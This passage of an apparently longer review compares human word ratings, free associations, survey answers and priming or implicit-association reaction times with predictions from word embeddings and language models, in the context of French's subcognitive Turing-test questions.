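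Published norms, which are collections of people's ratings, allow much longer lists than the fifty to a hundred questions French had in mind. *Machine individuality* (2026), a study of the quirks in language models' ratings, uses several of the main collections. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated 4,668 words, with about 33 ratings per word. For the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, 2,625 people rated 36,808 words on how strongly they experience each thing through senses such as sight, touch and smell, with about 19 ratings per word. These sensory ratings are close to French's question about the smell of a hospital corridor, but they cover single words, not combinations such as a radio as a musical instrument.

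### Placing words on a line between two opposites

A static word embedding shows how closely two words are related overall, but people can compare the same two things in different ways. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size and very different in how dangerous they are to us. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, extracted single properties with a method that needs no human ratings. It works as follows for the size of animals:

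1. Take the list of 300 numbers that the embedding holds for each word. The embedding they used, called GloVe, came from about 42 billion words of web text.
2. Choose three words for one end of the scale ("large", "big", "huge") and three for the other ("small", "little", "tiny").
3. Subtract each "small" word's list from each "large" word's list, which gives nine differences, and average them. The result is a direction that runs from small to large.
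4. Multiply an animal's list by this direction entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the animal's place on the scale.

Suppose each word had only two numbers, with "big" at (3, 1) and "small" at (1, 2). Subtracting "small" from "big" gives the direction (2, −1). If "horse" is (4, 2), its score is 4 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 6. If "mouse" is (1, 3), its score is −1, so the horse is ranked as larger.

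Grand and colleagues applied the method to 52 combinations of a category and a property, such as animals by danger or sports by speed, and had 25 people rate each combination. The method's scores had a median correlation of 0.47 with the average human ratings. The raters agreed well (the median reliability was 0.94), so adjusting for their disagreement raises the correlation only to 0.52. For two items picked at random, the method and the raters agreed on the order 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

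Results varied very widely around the median. First names by gender reached 0.94, while cities by cost came out at −0.15 and professions by whether people do them indoors or outdoors at −0.12. The names were relatively easy because the list had 20 common male names, 20 common female names and 10 unisex ones, so a method that only separates the male names from the female ones will score well. The failure on cities may come from the way people write about prices. Travel pages offer cheap flights to expensive cities, for instance, but nobody has checked this explanation. Danger and gender matched people's ratings well in every category that the experiment paired with them, but intelligence did so only in some, which fits French and Labiouse's trouble with cows and Americans.

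A few extreme items alone could produce a decent correlation, since plenty of people write about huge whales and tiny mice. To check this, Grand and colleagues took the 32 combinations where the method clearly worked and removed the ten items with the most extreme ratings from each. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. The raters also agreed less with each other about the remaining items, and a statistical test found no reliable difference between the two declines. So the method predicts ratings in the middle of the scale to some extent, but noticeably less well than at the ends.

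The researcher still has to choose the words for the two ends of the scale, much as Turney had to write his own queries. But the choice is more constrained, because the same six words are used for animals, mythological creatures and every other category.

### Why one end of the scale is not enough

Using both ends of a scale, such as "big" and "small", matches people's ratings better than using one. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.06. Even when they picked whichever end matched people better, the result was worse than using both. A word's closeness to "big" depends on many things besides size, such as whether the word tends to appear in text that discusses sizes at all. Its closeness to "small" depends on most of the same things, so subtracting one from the other removes their effect.

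This explains why PMI-IR rated John the best name for a mother as well as for a father. Take some invented PMI values for three names:

| Name | PMI with "father" | PMI with "mother" | "Mother" minus "father" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| John | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Spartacus | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Mary and John score high in both columns because both names appear in writing about families. Someone who looked only at the "father" column would conclude that Mary is a better name for a father than Spartacus. Only the difference puts the two men on one side and Mary on the other. It also has a simple meaning:

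$$\mathrm{PMI}(name,mother)-\mathrm{PMI}(name,father)=\log_2\frac{p(name\mid mother)}{p(name\mid father)}$$

A difference of 1 means the name appears twice as often in text windows that mention a mother as in those that mention a father.

Semantic projection does the same subtraction. Multiplying Mary's list of numbers by the direction from "father" to "mother" gives the same result as multiplying it by each word's list separately and subtracting. Embedding programs fit those products to the association strengths in the text, so the result is roughly Mary's association with "mother" minus her association with "father". The 0.94 for first names by gender is therefore a good answer to French and Labiouse's names test, although it comes from a different method and body of text.

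The subtraction shows which parent a name suits better but not whether it suits a parent at all, which is why John and Spartacus tie in the table. More seriously, many of French's questions are about things with no obvious opposite to subtract, such as a hiding place or a musical instrument. Even words that look like opposites may not behave that way. *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), a study of models that process speech, notes that people's ratings of how rounded and how pointed an invented word sounds are only weakly negatively related, because one word can sound a bit of both.

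### Better results from the same kind of evidence

The 0.47 could mean that writing contains only some of what people know about size, danger and cost, or that averaging word neighbourhoods into one list of numbers loses the rest. Ningyu Xu, Qi Zhang and colleagues tested a language model on the same 52 combinations in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025). They used the base version of Meta's Llama 3, which was trained only to predict the next word, without human feedback. They showed it some descriptions, each followed by the word it defined, and then a new description without its word. They predicted people's ratings from the model's internal representation at the point where it was about to give the missing word.

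| Method | Median correlation with people | After adjusting for raters' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Static embedding, one end of the scale | 0.06 | – |
| Static embedding, both ends | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 representations | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The correlation exceeded 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations and was weakest for clothing by age. (The Llama figures use rank correlation, which compares only the order of the items, so the columns are not strictly comparable.) Most of what the embedding missed was evidently available from text. Llama 3 also learned from more than 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), several hundred times as much text as GloVe, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the better method and how much from the extra text.

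Llama 3 did worse on a task in which people had looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Using Llama 3, Ningyu Xu and colleagues predicted people's choices correctly 52 percent of the time. Guessing would give 33 percent, and the highest achievable score is about 68 percent because people's choices are not fully consistent. The errors were concentrated in cases where people had chosen by colour or texture.

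### Asking a chatbot for the rating

Researchers can give a chatbot the instructions that the human raters received, instead of measuring the geometry of word vectors. For *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Qihui Xu, Yingying Peng and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words, four times each, and compared the results with the human ratings in the Glasgow and Lancaster norms.

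The 18 scales fall into three groups. Seven are non-sensory, such as how exciting a word is and how easily it calls up an image. Six concern sensation, and five concern actions with a part of the body, such as the hand or the torso. Most of the non-sensory scales correlated above 0.5 with people's average ratings. Agreement was weaker for sensation and weakest for action.

Qihui Xu and colleagues also made a comparison that is closer to French's test. They correlated each run of a model with each individual rater, and then correlated the raters with one another. If a model resembles a typical person less than two people resemble each other, the difference should show up. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence of such a shortfall:

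| Kind of scale | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sensation (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text, so they are cleaner evidence about writing than GPT-4 and Gemini, which also learned from images. Neither GPT-3.5 nor PaLM matched people on any scale of sensation or action. Raters agree less about action than about perception. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026) found that an individual's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at about 0.5 for action and 0.64 for perception. But this disagreement doesn't fully explain the models' low scores for action, because Qihui Xu and colleagues compared the models with pairs of people, so disagreement between people already lowered the score a model needed to match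 them.

These models are several generations old, though, and newer ones do better. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The models rated 751 English nouns on 14 scales for how strongly they related each word to things like colour, taste or emotion. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.76, against a ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did better. Two smaller models from Google's Gemma 3 family still scored far below the ceiling on the sensory scales. It is unclear how much of the newer models' improvement came from training on text, because developers now routinely train large models on images too.

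The choice of words also matters. In *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026) used 695 words that English-speaking children learn early, reasoning that people know these words more from handling and seeing things than from reading. They tested two versions of GPT-4o and two of Llama 3.1 on 21 scales. All four models' ratings correlated with people's above 0.82 on how concrete a word is, how easily it calls up an image, and how easily a body can interact with the thing it names. None reached 0.45 on how exciting or calming a word is. The models also did badly on how much a word sounds like what it means, as "zigzag" does and "menu" does not, which people judged after saying the word aloud.

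The success on the bodily interaction scale is striking because a text-only model never physically interacts with anything. Presumably writers mention holding cups and opening doors often enough for a model to predict which objects people handle. The intensity of a feeling may be harder to pick up, perhaps because people write about exciting things in all sorts of tones.

### When nobody names the scale

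If someone asks a model to rate how strongly "justice" relates to emotion, the model doesn't have to come up with emotion unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues therefore also repeated two older experiments in which people had listed whatever came to mind for an abstract word. In the larger one, each model listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 nouns, and a program sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social matters, and mere verbal associations. The researchers tested whether the nouns that drew emotional answers from people, for example, also drew them from the models.

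The properties that models listed mostly did not match those that people listed. No model's average correlation exceeded 0.38, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and GPT-5.4's was 0.30. The second experiment gave almost the same result. Models produced too many verbal associations and too few emotions, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably better. The contrast with ratings remained on the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, where the models reached 78 percent of the ceiling for ratings and 32 percent for listed properties.

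The program that sorted the answers may have made mistakes, but when two of the researchers re-sorted the output of three models by hand, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. Training after the prediction stage seems to explain part of the gap, because models that had only learned to predict text came moderately closer to people, though they showed the same overall pattern.

Some evidence also suggests that models contain more information than their answers show. Chlapanis and colleagues examined the two Gemma 3 models with a tool that splits a network's activity into separate signals. For most scales, they found a signal that correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8, sometimes more closely than the ratings the same model gave when asked. They chose the best match from many candidates, which tends to inflate the correlations.

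Nearly all of French's questions name the scale, so the rating results are the relevant ones for them. The lists matter more for open conversation, where a person volunteers that a word makes them uneasy. Studies of free association are also relevant to this difference between rating a word on a given scale and volunteering a reaction to it.

### Invented words

None of the word lists so far contain made-up names like "Flugly". French relied on such names because no list of prepared answers can cover them, and Turney's workaround, "Flu\*", dropped the second half of the name.

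The embedding program fastText can handle such words directly because it learns numbers for short runs of letters as well as for whole words. It builds the list of numbers for an unfamiliar word by combining the lists for its pieces. The list for "Flugly" would draw on those for "flu", "ugl" and "gly", so it would partly resemble the lists for "ugly" and "snugly". This is a fair mechanical version of French's own explanation of the name.

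Language models are also sensitive to the sound or spelling of new words. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2024), Cai, Duan and colleagues gave ChatGPT 20 invented words, half of which sound round to people and half spiky. It assigned a round shape to 79 percent of the round-sounding words and 49 percent of the others. When it continued sentences about people with invented names, it referred to a character as "she" 71 percent of the time if the name ended in a vowel, like Pelcra, and 25 percent if it ended in a consonant, like Pelcrad. English speakers lean the same way. Vicuna, a smaller model, showed both effects, though the shape effect was small (38 percent against 32).

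In a larger study, *Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters*, Zhao (2026) first had three language models rate 8,714 invented words on nine scales, including size, brightness and pleasantness. The words came in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "brev" and "brov". The models rated words with "i" as smaller, brighter and faster, and words with "o" as larger, darker and heavier. Zhao then showed people pairs of words and asked questions such as which sounds bigger. On 54 pairs selected because the models' ratings differed strongly, people chose the predicted word 85.3 percent of the time. On a broader set that covered all 220 letter contrasts, the predicted word made up 65.7 percent of individual choices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The majority chose the predicted word on 378 of the 440 pairs.

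Speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic who heard the words without seeing them written also chose the predicted one 68.4 percent of the time. Zhao suspects that the associations come from the experience of making the sounds, although the study didn't test this directly. If Zhao is right, this is a good example for Turney, because an association that started in the body has left enough traces in spelling and vocabulary for a machine without that experience to find it.

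The results are much weaker for the meaning of a whole invented word. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), Italian speakers saw a real word and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. For "alcolismo" (alcoholism), the choices were "enfi" and "mavinchi". Sixty people and five models answered the same 50 questions. The models' choices matched an individual person's between 48.5 and 58.8 percent of the time, and only one of ten results was reliably better than chance. FastText matched people 66.3 percent of the time.

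People disagree a lot about such questions. The average disagreement that Chen and colleagues report corresponds to a split of about 71 to 29, so even a program that always gave the majority's answer would match individuals only about 71 percent of the time. By that standard, fastText is close to perfect here and the language models are poor. But fastText had an advantage because the experimenters had used it to select the words, keeping only cases where it gave a clear difference between the two options. When the task was to match one invented word to one of two real words, four of the five language models beat chance in at least one version of the prompt, and the best (59.7 percent) did about as well as fastText (58.1 percent).

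Chen and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how language models split unfamiliar words. GPT-4o splits "mesetta" into "mes" and "etta", which keeps the Italian ending meaning "little". But it splits "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which means much to an Italian reader. FastText uses every overlapping run of letters, so it can't miss a meaningful one by splitting the word in the wrong place.

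Agreement between predictions and people's choices also varies by sense. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) compares predicted sensory ratings for invented words with how often people selected those words for each sense. The correlation was 0.69 for hearing, 0.56 for sight and 0.54 for taste, but only 0.18 for smell and 0.16 for touch. The significance levels imply about thirty words per sense, so the true correlations for smell and touch could still be moderate.

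"Flugly" is probably closer to the Italian test than to Zhao's, because its effect depends on the whole words it calls to mind rather than on whether it has an "i" or an "o". In Zhao's data, the models' ratings predicted well which letter people would prefer but predicted poorly how that preference varied with the rest of the word (a correlation of 0.27). None of these experiments asked people and machines which product or person an invented name suits, and all of them used models from 2025 or earlier.

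### Ratings that the model may have read

Turney could open the pages that matched his searches and check that none were about French's papers. Nobody can do that for most chatbots, because their developers don't publish the training text. Norms are public files, often listing thousands of words with their average ratings, so a model may have been trained on them. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has seen concreteness ratings for "table" and "freedom". Reproducing those ratings would be little evidence of how the model would rate a word it had never seen rated.

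There is good evidence that language models learn psychological questionnaires from their training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could reproduce the questions and scoring rules, and could adjust their answers to reach a given score.

However, memorized ratings can't explain all the results. The ratings of arousal and of sensation have been public for years, yet models still did poorly on them in the studies by Hagihara and Miyazawa and by Qihui Xu and colleagues. If models were only recalling published ratings, they should do about equally well on every published scale. Memory may still contribute to a high score on a particular scale, such as concreteness.

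Testing a model on words that no published list includes may not be enough to rule out help from published ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human sensory and action ratings for about 2,400 English words, then tested it on a separate set of 1,572. Before the training, its ratings for sight had a slightly negative correlation with people's. Afterwards, the correlation exceeded 0.8 on seven of the eleven scales. Training on Dutch ratings also improved its English ones. A model that had read part of a set of published ratings could therefore give better ratings for words outside that set, even in another language. But training on similar information in a question-and-answer format helped very little, so a model would probably need to have seen something that looks like ratings.

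*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends checking the training text for the ratings where developers have released it, or using ratings that people gave after the model's training ended, although outsiders usually can't verify that date. Zhao's design has the fewest problems because the models produced their ratings before any human answers existed. The static embeddings are also fairly safe, since Grand and colleagues collected their ratings for the study and used an existing embedding.

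### Errors that a correlation hides

A machine's ratings can correlate highly with people's over a long list even if one of its answers is ridiculous. Imagine 50 smells that people rate evenly from 1 to 10, and a machine that matches every rating except the one for a hospital corridor, which it rates 9 instead of 2. The correlation is still about 0.93. French's rule would also tolerate this error, because it adds up the differences over the whole list. But an interrogator who followed French and Labiouse's advice would run the machine in advance, find the error, and ask about it.

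Errors can also affect a whole group of words. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that people consider "in" and "more" rather more concrete than "of" and "because", while the models rated nearly all such small grammatical words as equally abstract. This hardly lowered the concreteness score over the full list, because nouns and verbs make up most of it. The models also sometimes ranked words in the right order but gave them the wrong ratings. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how easily the human body can interact with the things words refer to had a correlation of 0.83 with people's, but were distributed quite differently over the scale.

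Sometimes the ratings themselves are flawed. Most norms have people rate each word by itself, although many words have several meanings. A table can be furniture or rows of data, and you can only bump into the furniture. Trott and Bergen had people rate 112 such words in four different sentences each, and found that the usual ratings mostly reflect a word's more common meaning. A model could therefore be wrong about data tables and still match the standard ratings. GPT-4's ratings of the words in their sentences agreed reasonably closely with people's.

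Comparing averages also hides how much people differ. When Hagihara and Miyazawa asked each model for the same rating ten times, its answers varied less than different people's answers do. This has little effect on a correlation between averages, but an interrogator who asked ten copies of the machine and ten people the same question could tell the groups apart by how much their answers varied.

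## Comparisons with word associations, survey answers and reaction times

In free association experiments, the experimenter gives a cue word and the participant replies with the first word that comes to mind, often "cold" for "hot", "priest" for "church" or "work" for "hard". Because participants don't deliberate, the task is closer than rating tasks are to the network of associations that French had in mind.

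### Free association

The traditional explanation of these answers is learning by contiguity. In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that objects people experience together become linked in the imagination, so that thinking of one brings the other to mind. Cognitive psychologists later rejected this, arguing that people produce associations by working through complex structures of meaning. Word counts revived the older idea, which predicts that people will answer a cue with the words that appear near it in print. Church and Hanks had proposed PMI as a cheap substitute for association tests, and *The Computation of Word Associations* (Rapp, 2002) showed that direct co-occurrence counts can predict people's free associations.

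James was writing about objects, though, and French could have agreed with him entirely. James thought people link bread and butter because they have eaten them together. Extending this idea to text requires the further assumption that writers put two words together roughly when the things go together in life. Rapp's result suggests that this is true often enough to be useful.

People's word associations differ from co-occurrence counts in predictable ways. *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations* (Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe, 2026) studied 490 cues from the Small World of Words, a collection in which about 100 people answered each of more than 12,000 English cues. For about three quarters of the cues, people's answers tended to be more common words than the cue. PMI, by contrast, tends to give rare words high scores, such as "ramekin" with "butter", though hardly anyone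 would answer "ramekin". A program that predicts free associations therefore has to give some weight to how common the answer is. People also tended to answer abstract cues with something more concrete, as someone might say "judge" for "justice".

Rodriguez and colleagues gave the same cues to three language models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B (7B means 7 billion parameters, the adjustable values in the network). They gave each model every cue 100 times, to simulate 100 people. Like people, the models replied to rare cues with more common words and to abstract cues with more concrete ones, but the shift towards concrete words was larger in people.

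Larger models have had mixed results. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Xiao and colleagues collected associations from GPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, then built a network linking each cue word to the models' answers. Distances in that network matched people's judgments of how related two words are nearly as well as distances in a network built from human answers. The models' associations were less varied than people's and worse at predicting how quickly people recognise words.

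### Guessing what a hundred people said

The American game show *Family Feud* asks contestants to guess how people answered a survey and awards more points for more common answers. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) turned this into a test of common sense in *ProtoQA*. They took their training questions from the show and, for the hidden test, collected answers to each question from 100 crowd-workers. A model has to produce a ranked list that ideally covers all the typical answers.

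One of their questions asks for something that people usually do before they leave the house for work. Suppose 100 people answer as in the second column below (all the numbers are invented), and a model's list is "take a shower, check email, eat breakfast". The list earns 35 points for the shower, none for the email and 25 for breakfast, a total of 60. The best possible list of three would earn 80, so the model gets 75 percent of the available points.

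| Answer | People | Machine A, asked 100 times | Machine B, asked 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a shower | 35 | 100 | 28 |
| Eat breakfast | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Get dressed | 20 | 0 | 17 |
| Lock the door | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| Feed the cat | 8 | 0 | 10 |

In 2020, people did better than every model that Boratko and colleagues tried, by a meaningful gap on every measure. In *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models* (2021), a version of the language model BART was asked to name something a monk probably would not own. It listed money, car, gun, sword, boat, wine, shoes, coffee, beer and cat. The first few answers are sensible, but the last few are doubtful. Both results are out of date, since the models were far smaller and weaker than current ones.

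A ranked list still doesn't show whether a model has the proportions right, as the two machines in the table illustrate. Machine A gives the most common answer every time, so it gets a perfect score on a test that checks only the top answer. Its answers overlap with people's by only 35 percent, which is the total after taking the smaller of the two percentages for each answer. Machine B gets the top answer wrong because it gives breakfast slightly more often than the shower, but its overlap is 90 percent.

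Matching the top answer is easier because it only requires knowing which answer is most common, and that answer is usually well ahead. Matching the spread requires a good estimate of how common every answer is, including rare ones. Many scoring rules also reward ignoring the spread. If the aim is to match one randomly chosen person, Machine A succeeds 35 percent of the time and Machine B 23 percent. Another randomly chosen person would succeed about 25 percent of the time. So a machine can agree with people more often than they agree with each other by never giving an unusual answer.

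### Too typical

Large models behave much like Machine A in free association. When 100 people heard "beach", 47 said "sand" and the group gave 30 different answers. Qwen said "sand" 100 times out of 100. Llama gave four different answers and said "sand" 31 percent of the time, while Mistral gave 17 and said "sand" 49 percent of the time.

The table gives Rodriguez and colleagues' averages over all 490 cues. Their typicality score is how many standard deviations an answer's popularity among people lies above the average popularity of the answers people gave to that cue. An answer that nobody gave has a popularity of zero. The temperature controls how often a model picks something other than its most probable word.

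| Who answered | Different first answers per cue | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38.4 | 1.67 |
| Mistral, temperature 1 | 14.5 | 1.50 |
| Llama, temperature 1 | 6.8 | 1.81 |
| Qwen, temperature 1 | 1.4 | 2.56 |
| Mistral, temperature 2 | 33.8 | 0.63 |
| Llama, temperature 2 | 27.5 | 1.00 |
| Qwen, temperature 2 | 2.6 | 2.47 |

Qwen's answers are much more typical than an average person's, and Rodriguez and colleagues compare it to a single prototypical participant. Raising the temperature hardly changed Qwen's answers. Mistral produced almost as many different answers as people did at temperature 2, but as the temperature rose, more of its answers were ones that few or no people give. None of the twelve combinations of model and temperature matched the human answers in both variety and typicality.

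The models' uniformity is hard to explain, because training on next-word prediction should teach the proportions. If 47 percent of writers would continue a passage with "sand", the best prediction gives "sand" a 47 percent chance. But writers continuing a passage are not answering a survey, so the proportions in text may differ from those in survey answers. All three models were also further trained to follow instructions, which tends to reward a good answer over a representative range of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that size matters, since Qwen is the largest of the three. Three models from three companies are too few to separate these explanations. All three also date from 2024 or earlier.

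Emotional words show a similar pattern. *The truth is no diaper* (Vintar and Javoršek, 2025) found a moderate overlap between the associations of people and of language models. The models' answers were more predictable and tended to amplify the emotion in the cue.

In a free-association test, French's rule of choosing the candidate whose answers are closer to the human average would favour Qwen over most real people. A shrewder interrogator would give fifty cues and become suspicious if none of the replies was strange.

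### Semantic priming

French's most direct subcognitive test was associative priming. Psychologists call the first word of each pair the prime, and the priming effect is how much faster people respond to the second word when the prime is related to it than when it is unrelated. This effect is small. In *The semantic priming project* (Hutchison, Balota and colleagues, 2013), 768 people at four universities responded to 1,661 English words, and related primes sped them up by about 23 to 25 milliseconds.

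French's interrogator would compare the size of the priming effect across many word pairs, so an average effect was not enough. In an earlier study, *Predicting semantic priming at the item level*, Hutchison, Balota and colleagues (2007) tried to predict the size of the effect for each of 300 pairs of associated words. Some participants decided whether the second word was a real word, and others read it aloud. The 15 predictors included the length and frequency of the words, how often people give the second word as a free association to the first, and the similarity of the two words according to LSA, the method that Turney had compared with his own.

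Together the variables explained 25 percent of the variation between pairs in the word-recognition task and 10 percent in reading aloud. Much of that came from properties of single words, such as how slowly people generally recognise the second word. People's free associations predicted priming in both tasks, but LSA similarity, which is calculated from text, predicted it in neither. French's view therefore looked fairly good in 2007.

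Text-based measures do much better in the larger project's data. The length, frequency and spelling of the two words explain 38.9 percent of the variation in word-recognition times. Adding a similarity score based on co-occurrence in film and television subtitles raises this to 45.7 percent, while adding LSA similarity instead raises it to 43.9 percent. For the 2,904 pairs that also have association norms, the total is 41.7 percent with people's free associations and 42.3 percent with the subtitle score. For reading aloud, free associations are slightly ahead, at 32.7 percent against 31.9.

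The change has at least two causes. First, the subtitle collection holds about 385 million words, while the text behind the usual LSA scores holds about 11 million. Second, Hutchison and colleagues in 2007 predicted the size of the priming effect among pairs that were all related, whereas the 45.7 percent figure covers response times across related and unrelated pairs together, so a measure gains a good deal just by telling the two kinds apart. This second cause doesn't explain the result for the 2,904 pairs, which were all associates. For those pairs, the text measure still did as well as people's own answers in word recognition.

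### How much of priming is noise

Predictions for a single word pair are hard to check because the human figures are unreliable. In *The (un)reliability of item-level semantic priming effects*, Heyman, Bruninx and colleagues (2018) had 40 people respond to the same 134 words in two sessions four weeks apart. The average priming effect was clear both times, but the effects for individual words were "extremely unreliable". In the Semantic Priming Project, reliability for individual pairs ranged from 0.08 to 0.35, on a scale where 1 means a repeat of the experiment would give the same results.

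The reliability of priming measurements sets a noise ceiling on how well text can predict them. Even a perfect predictor would have an expected correlation no higher than the square root of the reliability, which is about 0.28 for a reliability of 0.08 and 0.59 for a reliability of 0.35. Some of the earlier failures to predict priming from text may therefore be due more to the measurements than to the text. Averages also hide differences between people. Heyman and colleagues give the example of "sprouts", which some people link to "disgusting" and others to "delicious".

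More data makes measurements of priming for single word pairs more reliable. Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages. People responded faster to a word after a related one, by 0.12 standard deviations on average, and the size of the effect varied between languages. Reliability for single word pairs rose to 0.56, and the researchers estimate that reaching 0.80 would take about 557 people per condition.

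When Buchanan and colleagues split each participant's trials in half, the amount of priming in one half barely predicted the amount in the other, with a reliability of only 0.08. This matters a great deal for French, because his interrogator has to time individual candidates.

### The Implicit Association Test

Another reaction-time method averages away much of this noise by testing groups of words. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, people use two keys to sort words into categories as fast as they can. In one round, flowers and pleasant words share one key, while insects and unpleasant words share the other. In another round, flowers and insects swap keys. People are much faster with the first pairing, which psychologists take as a sign that people link flowers with pleasantness.

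Researchers usually summarize the result as an effect size, the difference between the two average times divided by a standard deviation. By convention, an effect size of 0.8 is large. Greenwald and colleagues' 32 participants had an effect size of 1.35 for flowers and insects.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, built a counterpart for text, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They used static GloVe embeddings from 840 billion words of web text and, where possible, the same word lists as the psychologists. For flowers and insects it works as follows:

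1. Measure how close "rose" is to each of 25 pleasant words, such as "sunrise", and take the average. Closeness here is the cosine, which is 1 when two words' lists of numbers point in the same direction.
2. Do the same with 25 unpleasant words, such as "vomit", and subtract. If "rose" averages 0.30 with the pleasant words and 0.10 with the unpleasant ones, its score $s$ is 0.20.
3. Repeat this for all 25 flowers and 25 insects.
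4. Subtract the insects' average score from the flowers' and divide by the standard deviation of all 50 scores:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{\text{flowers}}(s)-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{insects}}(s)}{\operatorname{sd}_{\text{all 50 words}}(s)}$$

The subtraction in step 2 is the same device that made semantic projection work. Caliskan and colleagues used embeddings because raw co-occurrence counts had given much weaker results in pilot work on free associations. They replicated all eight IAT findings that they tried:

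| What the test compares | People's effect size | Text effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, by pleasantness | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons, by pleasantness | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European American and African American names, by pleasantness | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Young and old people's names, by pleasantness | 1.42 | 1.21 |
| Male and female names, by career or family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
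| Mathematics and arts, by gender | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science and arts, by gender | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| Mental and physical disease, by whether it is temporary | 1.01 | 1.38 |

Guessing would get the direction right eight times out of eight only once in 256 attempts. The result is also good evidence that the associations can be learned without personal experience, since GloVe learned them from text alone. A system trained on ordinary writing can also absorb prejudice without anyone intending it to.

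Caliskan and colleagues warn that the effect sizes in the two columns aren't directly comparable, because the human figure describes variation in people's response times while the text figure describes variation among words. The text figure also cannot exceed 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) note in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the same work. Across the eight rows, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.14. Eight points are too few to conclude much from, but there is no sign in the table that the text effect is larger where the human effect is larger.

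*Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data* (Bhatia and Walasek, 2023) had enough data to test this properly, with about 200,000 responses to 95 IATs from Project Implicit, which runs such tests online. The pairs included dogs and cats, astrology and science, and Denzel Washington and Tom Cruise. The WEAT explained 13 percent of the variation in the size of people's preferences, a correlation of about 0.36.

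Their alternative did twice as well. They trained a program to predict from a word's embedding how pleasant people rate the word, then used it to estimate the pleasantness of each concept in an IAT. This explained 26 percent of the variation overall, and 55 percent for the IATs that used words instead of pictures. Because the program learned from human ratings, the result doesn't show what can be predicted from text alone, but it does suggest that the embeddings contain more information about pleasantness than the WEAT extracts. The program wrongly rated Pepsi as more pleasant than Coke, probably because "coke" is also a drug and a fuel.

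Like semantic projection, the WEAT and the IAT give only relative results. Neither test's result is enough to show hostility towards a group, since people may like both groups, but this isn't a problem for comparing text with people.

Bhatia and Walasek's program predicted people's reaction times better than it predicted any of 11 kinds of attitude they stated when asked directly. Of these attitudes, it best predicted people's view of what their culture thinks, accounting for 13 percent of the variation. Writing seems to reflect the shared associations people reveal under time pressure more closely than it reflects the preferences they report. This is the study's most interesting result for the dispute between French and Turney, because French had such shared, unreported associations in mind.

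### Could a machine have the right priming strengths?

French's claim about priming now looks wrong for the broad pattern. Text is enough to predict which words will speed up responses to which others, and in word recognition it predicts response times about as well as people's free associations do. None of these experiments timed a machine, but a program could use such predictions to delay its answers accordingly, without anyone entering the association strengths by hand.

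The evidence is much weaker for single word pairs. Text measures and people's free associations both leave most of the differences between pairs unexplained, and much of what remains is noise. An interrogator would face the same problem. If a candidate's priming effect is 0.12 standard deviations, she would need more than 500 related and 500 unrelated trials just to detect any priming at a threshold of two standard errors. Comparing dozens of pairs would take far more. A real person's profile over a reasonable number of trials would be mostly random, which adds to the advantage that French's rule gives a machine that reproduces the group's averages.

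French could still be right about some associations. Certain word pairs may reliably speed up nearly everyone's responses because of something people do or feel, even though writers seldom put the words near each other. Finding them would require measuring priming precisely for thousands of pairs and checking whether those that text predicts poorly have to do with the body. The many-language data, which have a reliability of 0.56 for single pairs, are a reasonable place to start.

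## What people blind from birth learn from language

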